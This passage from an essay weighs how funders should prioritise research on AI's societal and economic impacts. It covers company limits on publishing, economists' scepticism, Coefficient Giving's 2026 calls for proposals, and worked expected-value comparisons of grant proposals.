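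Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of *We Must Act Now*, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) says he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji, who runs the team, reports to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, who has a reputation for political damage control.

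OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But because the company also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean OpenAI should act on the problems its economists find, or that it should be careful about publishing them. Both articles repeat a WIRED report that relied partly on unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

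An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. When he left in October 2024, he said that the company's high profile made it hard for him to publish on every topic he cared about. OpenAI broke up his team and reassigned its economic research group, according to Fortune (2024).

The problem may not be limited to OpenAI. In Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Brad Carson, a former university president, says that academics who moved to the technology industry have sent him policy papers that their employers wouldn't let them publish. He doesn't name the employers, so his claim is hard to check, and he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms.

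In other cases, companies share more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announces data that anyone can download on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the funded teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative findings, so a company can pay for research without controlling the results. The arrangement differs for OpenAI's own staff. According to its job advertisement *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, work on AI's social impact will contribute to external publications "where appropriate".

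OpenAI decides what data to release, and outsiders can't tell what it has left out. Data releases can still be used to test how much access matters. If a lack of data has been holding researchers back, papers on AI in the workplace should multiply in the year or two after a release, and faster than AI papers that don't need such data.

Company data matter most for research on AI that people already use. They could help researchers measure how fast firms adopt AI, or find out whether it has started to replace whole jobs. But researchers can't use them to work out what should replace a tax on wages, or what would stop a government from using AI to entrench itself. So company secrecy explains gaps in research on existing AI better than it explains why the field is small.

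### Doubt about the subject, or about the answers

The lack of research may be a reasonable choice, though the explanations so far mostly treat it as a failure. Many economists doubt that transformative AI is near, and if they are right, the field is less important than its supporters think. In a University of Chicago survey described by Exame, only 11 percent of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade.

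These doubts have a basis in economic history. Carollo and colleagues class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and raises productivity over many years. Someone who expects AI to follow that pattern has reason to study adoption in existing firms rather than an economy without workers. Storm, in a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, goes further and compares the claims of AI leaders to Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell's point was that we have no reason to believe a teapot orbits the sun just because it is too small for any telescope to see and nobody can disprove it.

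The comparison works against claims without a date or a measurable result, but less well against a forecast that AI will do a specified job by 2028, which anyone can check that year. The survey result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns unemployment within ten years. An economist could expect AI to transform science or warfare without expecting many people to lose their jobs.

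An assessor should count doubt about transformative AI only once. An assessor who has already used a 10 percent chance of transformative AI to estimate importance shouldn't also dismiss the field because economists are sceptical. One who used 50 percent should be able to say what they know that the sceptics don't, for the same reason that a donor should hesitate before assuming that other funders have missed something.

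The other defence of doing little research is that nobody can answer the questions yet. Even the economists who want more research admit that they can foresee little. Lichtenberg quotes the warning that "it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". A tax system designed now for one kind of AI could be useless if another kind arrives. Later researchers will have real data and better tools, and the response to COVID shows that economists can produce a lot of research once an event has begun. A researcher who expects to learn ten times as much by waiting five years has a good reason to wait.

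Waiting is a mistake when the answer is needed before the event. It is also unnecessary when the answer would hold across many scenarios, as findings on how governments have coped with sudden losses of revenue might. An assessor should therefore judge tractability question by question, starting with what earlier attempts achieved. If several capable teams have tried to forecast wages after full automation and their results depend entirely on their assumptions, another team will probably do no better. But if almost nobody has tried, the assessor can infer little from the lack of results about how hard the question is.

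A survey could help separate the two explanations by asking economists how likely they think transformative AI is within ten years, how much of their time they spend on it, and what they would work on if they had a secure salary and were certain it was coming. If doubt that it is coming is the main cause, economists who think it likely should already spend much more time on it than the others. If they don't, and say they wouldn't know where to start, the questions themselves are probably the obstacle. If they can readily name a project but say nobody would publish or fund it, a donor could help.

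The assessor may still be unsure why the field is small. Suppose doubling the field would solve 1 percent of the problem if others have merely overlooked it, but 0.01 percent if nobody can answer the questions yet. Someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely should expect a doubling to solve about 0.5 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the questions can't be answered yet should expect about 0.11 percent. The second estimate is nearly five times smaller, which lowers the tractability score by about 1.3 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. That could change a close ranking, but it wouldn't overturn a lead of four points.

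## Deciding what to fund: neglectedness against feasibility

A funder who thinks impacts research gets too little money still has to choose among proposals, but the scores used so far describe whole fields. Tractability, for example, is an average over everything that extra money in a field would pay for. Feasibility is whether the people proposing a particular project can produce a result that someone can use.

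A research question can be tractable even when a particular project on it is not feasible, and a feasible project can address part of a question that is mostly intractable. Economists could probably learn a lot about how to replace taxes on wages, but a team that needs confidential tax records can't do its study if the treasury refuses access. Nobody knows how to predict whether a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would still answer to them. Yet a historian could finish, within two years, a study of governments that relied on oil revenue, and a commission drafting a constitution could use it.

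Once a proposal arrives, reviewers should estimate the feasibility of that project instead of relying on the average for the field. If they have already considered how hard the question is, they shouldn't mark the proposal down again because the field is hard.

### Equal returns and the bar

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy divided its money among causes in global health and poverty. The organisation moves money to causes where an extra dollar would do more good. Returns in those causes fall as it uses up the best opportunities, and it keeps moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every cause.

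Equalizing returns across causes can require very unequal budgets. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while tumours killed about 7,420 people in that age group in high-income countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost only $5 to $6.50 per child per year. A funder choosing between malaria and childhood cancer in America would start with malaria and pay for cancer treatment only when the remaining malaria opportunities were no better.

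Comparing such different grants requires a common unit. Open Philanthropy's unit is the benefit of giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. The value of raising people's incomes is

50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + proportional rise) × years.

A 1 percent rise in income counts the same however much a person earns, and $1 is worth 100 units to someone who lives on $500 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units.

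A grant must offer a minimum return, called the "bar". In 2021 the bar was 1,000 units per dollar, equivalent to a year of healthy life for $100, and Oehlsen writes that the organisation has updated it since. If a grant falls short, the organisation saves the money for a better one. If the organisation keeps failing to find good enough grants, it lowers the bar.

At a bar of 1,000, a $500,000 study must have an expected value of 500 million units. Raising the incomes of a million people by 1 percent for one year is worth about 498 million units, so a study with that expected effect would roughly meet the bar.

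The charity evaluator GiveWell carried $110 million over into 2022 because it couldn't find enough opportunities that were sufficiently cost-effective, according to Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*. Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy said that GiveWell could become "less picky" as more donors joined. Unspent money may therefore reflect a funder's high bar, and is weak evidence of whether the funder has overlooked a field.

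For unfamiliar causes, Open Philanthropy uses importance, neglectedness and tractability to judge where it might find grants that exceed its funding threshold. Oehlsen writes mainly about human health and poverty, but she also applies the three criteria to the organisation's work on farm animal welfare. In 2020 the organisation was still deciding what threshold to use for grants meant to benefit the long-term future, including those on AI.

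### What made AI grants hard to choose

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated many of those grants, described the problem in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He found it difficult to know which intermediate goals would improve the odds that transformative AI would turn out well. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. So he was often unsure whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, even if it was feasible.

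He uses a calculation to show how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If there is also a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. A field where such harm is common can be very neglected and still offer few grants above the bar.

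Open Philanthropy therefore funded research on which goals were worth pursuing, advice to governments and companies, and training for newcomers. It also funded work towards a few goals it had become confident in. It later gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years to do research and prepare people to enter AI governance.

*Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022) lists questions whose answers could direct much larger sums of money. Some concern technical alignment, but others belong to impacts research or macrostrategy, such as what the first hugely important use of AI will be and what a realistic best case for the arrival of transformative AI would look like.

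He considered most of the questions "extremely hard to investigate productively". He estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions across all organisations with more than one employee. He expected to find few well-targeted ways to spend money on a good transition until researchers made more progress.

If he was right, the field was extremely neglected but still couldn't use much money, because it lacked people who could do the work. A reader considering a grant programme for such research similarly observed that many people supported others in trying, but few had put in substantial effort themselves. Both remarks date from 2022 or soon after, so they don't show how many capable researchers are available now.

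### More weight on importance

Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has come to give importance significantly more weight among the three criteria. It has found that big, hard problems can offer better opportunities than smaller, easier ones. It still prefers neglected causes, but will enter a crowded one if the problem is important enough and its staff know the area well enough to spot a gap.

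It also gives tractability somewhat less weight, because a problem that looks hopeless in the second year of a programme can become tractable by the fifth. Its example is the "Yes In My Backyard" movement for building more homes, which it supported early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. Oehlsen says that tractability is typically the hardest criterion to assess and that many causes fall in a vague middle range. Tractability scores can't do much to rank those causes, because the scores hardly differ.

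The housing example is weak evidence that funding difficult fields early usually works, because the funder chose a success as its example. We would also need to know how many fields that seemed hopeless stayed that way. Still, the argument that nobody can predict political change several years ahead applies to most policies that research on AI's societal impacts might recommend.

All these changes favour research on AI's societal impacts. Its importance could be enormous, nobody can measure its tractability, and it may soon be less neglected if the money companies and foundations have pledged arrives. But Coefficient Giving has relaxed its requirements for fields more than its requirements for the people and projects it funds. It still sees the choice of a programme's leader as critical and will stay out of an area if it can't find the right one.

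### The June 2026 call for proposals

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* invited proposals to prepare for AI's effects on health and incomes. The organisation said that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth doesn't focus on the possibility of transformative AI. It expected to give $10 million to $30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

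Mousa (2026), a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, set out the details in a post with the same title as the call. Applicants had until 21 August to ask for one of three sizes of grant:

- Exploratory grants of less than $100,000 pay for writing, short policy papers, prototypes and studies of what a larger project could do.
- Standard grants of $100,000 to $1 million pay for new staff, larger research programmes or an organisation of one to three people.
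- Major grants of $1 million to $10 million pay for larger organisations and infrastructure, and applicants need an invitation to submit a full proposal.

If the average grant were $500,000, the money would pay for 20 to 60 grants. A single $10 million grant would use up the lower estimate.

Many of the suggested projects are impacts research or depend on it. One is a quarterly report on how AI affects outsourcing jobs in poorer countries, where losing these jobs could shrink the tax base that supports health and welfare systems. Another is a small team to plan an international institution that would bring AI's benefits to the global poor, as the Global Fund does with treatments for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

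Coefficient Giving excluded projects that simply use AI in clinics, farms or schools, and left extinction-level threats to another of its funds. It was open to work on rich countries but thought work on poorer ones was probably more neglected, according to Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), an Israeli university's summary of the call. It was especially keen to start new organisations and to support practical work directly.

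### Hiring people before choosing the project

Mousa writes that Coefficient Giving would rather get people working on the main parts of the problem than fund research projects specified in advance, because nobody knows which scenario will occur. She adds that the organization is unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. A proposal might meet this condition by naming someone who faces a decision and showing that the research is very likely to inform it and that a wrong decision would do significant harm.

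These preferences conflict, because a researcher who has promised to inform a particular decision has less freedom to change her project if she finds a surprising result.

An applicant can satisfy both criteria by deciding who will use the research first and leaving the method open. Suppose a former official proposes to spend two years helping her country's finance ministry prepare for the loss of outsourcing jobs. She can already say that her work would help the ministry decide how to replace the lost tax revenue, even if she doesn't yet know whether the ministry most needs a survey of employers or a new revenue model. A theorist who wants to understand how political power shifts when labour loses its value also needs to leave the method open, but may not be able to name anyone who would act on the answer.

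The call therefore favours people who already know decision-makers. That makes sense for a funder that judges grants by their effects on health and income, but the call covers only part of impacts research. It may also disadvantage some of the newcomers Coefficient Giving said it welcomed, because when a project is unspecified, reviewers have little to judge except the applicant's record.

In July, David Reinstein asked in a comment how much of the argument applicants had to fit into the first application form's 2,000 characters, and whether there was a shortlist of criteria beyond importance, neglectedness and tractability.

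### The AI governance call

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, was more explicit about its criteria. At the first stage, reviewers looked mainly at whether the plan could plausibly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, whether the applicants had done similar work before, and whether they showed good strategic judgement. Later, reviewers also examined the project's risks, budget and scale.

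| | Health and wellbeing call, June 2026 | AI governance call, closed January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Better health and higher incomes | Lower risk of global catastrophe |
| Usual size | From under $100,000 to $10 million in total | $200,000 to $2 million a year at first |
| Usual length | Two years | One to two years at first |
| Applicants | Welcomes people new to the subject | Prefers a research record and an established institution |
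| New organisations | Especially welcome | Discouraged if their aims are broad |
| What research must show | A clear path to impact | Potentially important implications for strategy or policy |

Some impacts research could qualify for neither call. For example, the benefits of studying how AI might weaken parliaments are hard to express as health or income, and such a study would qualify for the governance call only if its author could connect it to a global catastrophe.

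A useful test for research, suggested in the governance call, is whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A study can pass this test before anyone knows what it will find. For example, if economists found that automation would soon halve a government's revenue from wage taxes, the government would need other taxes. If they found no such danger, it could leave the tax system alone.

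When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it wanted its staff to spend more of their time finding and filling gaps that might be critical to a good transition. It didn't say that it was closing the call because AI governance had enough money, and it expected its overall giving in the area to grow in 2026. Muehlhauser noted in 2020 that annual spending on AI governance depended heavily on available staff time and on which opportunities turned up. Low spending can therefore reflect a shortage of people to assess grants, which another donor could help relieve by doing its own assessments.

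Funders can also leave an area altogether. Coefficient Giving planned $8 million to $10 million in funding for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in early February 2026. Later that month, it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned.

A project that doesn't fit one funder may still be feasible with another, since AI companies fund different kinds of work. Anthropic's research fund has a $1 million minimum for direct grants, so it can pay for a trial of income support that a small grant couldn't cover, but not for one economist with a promising idea. OpenAI's research exchange pays for small projects, though mainly empirical ones that use its tools.

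### Fields that are too small to absorb money

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, points out that the first people to work on a problem have to start from scratch. They have no existing knowledge to build on, every employee of a new organisation is a beginner, and donors have never heard of the problem. He had seen this with the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. A donor funding a familiar intervention, such as a suicide hotline, could support existing organisations, whose staff can teach others.

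Suppose a new field needs $400,000 before it produces anything, and each further $100,000 produces one useful study. A grant of $500,000 would fund one study, and $1 million would fund six. A donor who split $2 million equally among five such fields would get no studies, but the same sum in one field would produce 16. One reader of Šimčikas's post suggested that donors should judge neglectedness by the size of the investment they are prepared to make, because the next dollar alone may achieve nothing.

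Coefficient Giving, by contrast, reports that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far. In 2024 it started a fund to reduce lead poisoning and spent $42 million in the first year, more than tripling the rate of philanthropic spending on the problem. So a small field can sometimes absorb a lot of money quickly. But proven ways to reduce lead exposure already existed, so the fund had less to invent than most researchers studying AI's societal impacts would.

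How hard it is to start work in a neglected area depends partly on what newcomers can bring from other fields. When another reader suggested that baitfish campaigners could use the methods of other animal campaigns, Šimčikas replied that some, such as lobbying for new laws, would transfer, but that putting pressure on companies probably wouldn't work. Existing methods also help with some questions about AI's societal impacts more than others. An expert on pension finance can use familiar models to study pensions after mass automation, but a political scientist who studies how AI might help a government stay in power has much less to start from.

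Šimčikas calls set-up costs a minor argument against new causes, because learning whether a cause is promising may justify them. In *saulius's Quick takes*, he called the welfare of wild animals "too neglected" for work on it to have a huge effect right away. Campaigners for farmed animals already know some goals that help, but campaigners for wild animals still have to find them. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty identifying helpful goals in AI governance. In such a field, the first grants should go to finding out which goals are worth pursuing.

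Large funders also want projects that can grow. Coefficient Giving thinks billions of dollars in new philanthropic money may arrive in the coming years, and a big question is whether there will be enough concrete plans and leaders to carry them out. Its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" offers $200,000 to $10 million to start new funds for neglected problems in health and wellbeing, and $10 million to $50 million or more to expand existing ones. Coefficient Giving will consider whether each fund could attract and cost-effectively spend at least $100 million from other donors. A funder with that aim may pass over a field that could use only $2 million a year, even if that money would do a great deal of good.

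### Fields that may not be ready in time

A new field may need years to train researchers and persuade governments to listen, and transformative AI could arrive first. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it arrives within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and that the research is useless afterwards. If it does arrive in that decade, a programme that takes five years to produce results has a 50 percent chance of being too late, compared with 20 percent for a two-year project. If transformative AI were certain to arrive within four years, again with an even spread, the five-year programme would always be too late and the two-year project would be too late half the time.

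Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore favour funding people who can begin work now over funding new doctoral programmes. Economists who already study taxes or unemployment don't need to retrain from scratch, and many of them changed subject within months during the COVID pandemic. Karnofsky thought that a talented generalist could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on AI alignment within a year. A reader replied that it would take much longer, because they would also have to understand how AI systems work. Alignment is a technical subject, so Karnofsky's estimate is only a rough guide to how fast people could learn impacts research.

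The calculation above also undervalues slow projects, because research can still be useful after transformative AI arrives. Firms may take years to reorganise, and a government that missed the chance to prepare for the first job losses could still prepare for later ones.

Some preparations have to start early because nobody can speed them up. Mousa mentions the capacity to run clinical trials and approve drugs in poorer countries, which would matter if AI produced many new treatments at once. A long lead time is a reason to fund such work now if it could still be ready in time, but otherwise the money should go to work that can be finished sooner.

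### Exploratory work and the demand for a path to impact

Funders that require a clear path to impact may screen out exploratory research, whose uses nobody can foresee. Oehlsen concedes that her organisation's framework might lead it to overlook basic science for this reason, and to overrate small improvements and underrate the possibility of transformation. This is a serious weakness for a funder interested in transformative AI.

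Research with an obvious user can be extremely valuable, though. As the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the danger of losing control of the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a law that Carter had helped draft. By 2013 it had helped to dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Muehlhauser uses this case to show how much good governing a technology can do.

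The report probably deserves only part of the credit, since the senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan. The case is also a famous success, and many other reports presented to senators have presumably had no effect. But it shows one possible path to impact, in which a problem had just become urgent, a few people had the power to act, and someone could arrange a meeting.

Much of the conflict between neglectedness and feasibility disappears if the funder asks only what would change under each plausible answer to a research question, as in the AI governance call. Karnofsky's questions are very open-ended, but he explains how an answer to each could redirect money or change what AI companies do. This test still excludes work that only other researchers would use immediately, such as a better definition or a historical case study. Karnofsky thinks doing such narrower work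 is reasonable, especially for practice, but he also sees some value in tackling the big question directly, because even an imperfect report lets others see which details need more work.

A funder can also set aside a little money for exploratory grants and hold those grants to a lower standard. Open Philanthropy once gave the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance. Twenty grants of that size would cost less than $500,000.

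Karnofsky suggests an even cheaper way to find out who can do this kind of work:

1. Read a question and try to imagine spending a day on it.
2. Learn just enough background to start.
3. Take a day off and see whether you manage two hours of focused work.
4. Free up four weeks and see whether you manage about 60 hours and feel that you are making progress.
5. Spend several months on a draft that argues for at least one useful point.

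He expects most people to stop within the first three steps, before they have given up a job or needed a grant. At a salary of $150,000 a year, the four weeks would cost about $11,500 per person, so paying 40 people to try would cost a funder about $460,000. Someone would still have to judge the drafts, because hours of focused work don't show that the results are good.

### Choosing between two proposals

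Reviewers of the forecasting proposals judged separately how likely each project was to succeed and how much a success would matter. We can use the same method to compare two hypothetical proposals that cost $500,000 each. One is in an empty field and has a 5 percent chance of producing a usable result, while the other is in a busier field and has a 40 percent chance.

The project in the empty field has a 5% chance of producing a usable result, and the project in the busier field has a 40% chance. To maximize expected value, the funder should choose the project in the empty field only if a usable result there would be worth more than eight times as much as one in the busier field.

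The funder should also check both proposals against the bar. At 1,000 units per dollar, the project in the busier field passes if success would raise the incomes of about 2.5 million people by 1 percent for a year. Success in the empty field would have to do the same for about 20 million. Both projects could fail this test. If both pass, the funder should fund both if it can.

The value of a result depends on what people would do differently because of it. The first study of a question might, for example, stop a government from making an expensive mistake, while the fortieth might only refine a policy that already works. A low budget doesn't by itself make a result eight times as valuable. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar produces eight times as much progress in a field with an eighth of the money, if the two fields are otherwise alike. But that figure is an average that already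 includes failed projects, so multiplying it by the 5 percent would count the risk of failure twice.

Small changes to the assumptions can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | How many times as valuable the empty field's result must be |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Its real chance of success is 2% | 20 |
| Its real chance of success is 10% | 4 |
| It also has a 2% chance of doing equally great harm | 13.3 |
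| Even if it fails, it leaves behind data worth a tenth of the busier field's result | 6 |
| Half the time, someone else would have produced the busier field's result anyway | 4 |

Few reviewers can tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, but that difference moves the threshold from 20 times to 4 times. If the funder thinks the result in the empty field would be worth about ten times as much, it can't choose confidently from these estimates. If it expects the result to be worth 100 times as much, or only twice as much, the uncertainty hardly matters, because both estimates lead to the same choice.

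A pilot study can lower the expected cost of a risky project. Suppose the project in the empty field has a 5 percent chance of success because there is a 10 percent chance that the question can be answered and, if it can, a 50 percent chance that this team will answer it. A $50,000 pilot shows whether the question can be answered, and the funder pays the remaining $450,000 only if it can. This lowers the expected cost from $500,000 to $95,000 and leaves the chance of success at 5 percent.

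If the funder can find enough similar questions, $500,000 spent this way would produce an average of 0.26 usable results, compared with 0.4 in the busier field. A result in the empty field would then need to be only about 1.5 times as valuable as one in the busier field. Real pilots make mistakes, but the threshold would rise only to 2.3 if the pilot wrongly ruled out half of the answerable questions. It would stay at 8 if the pilot always recommended more research.
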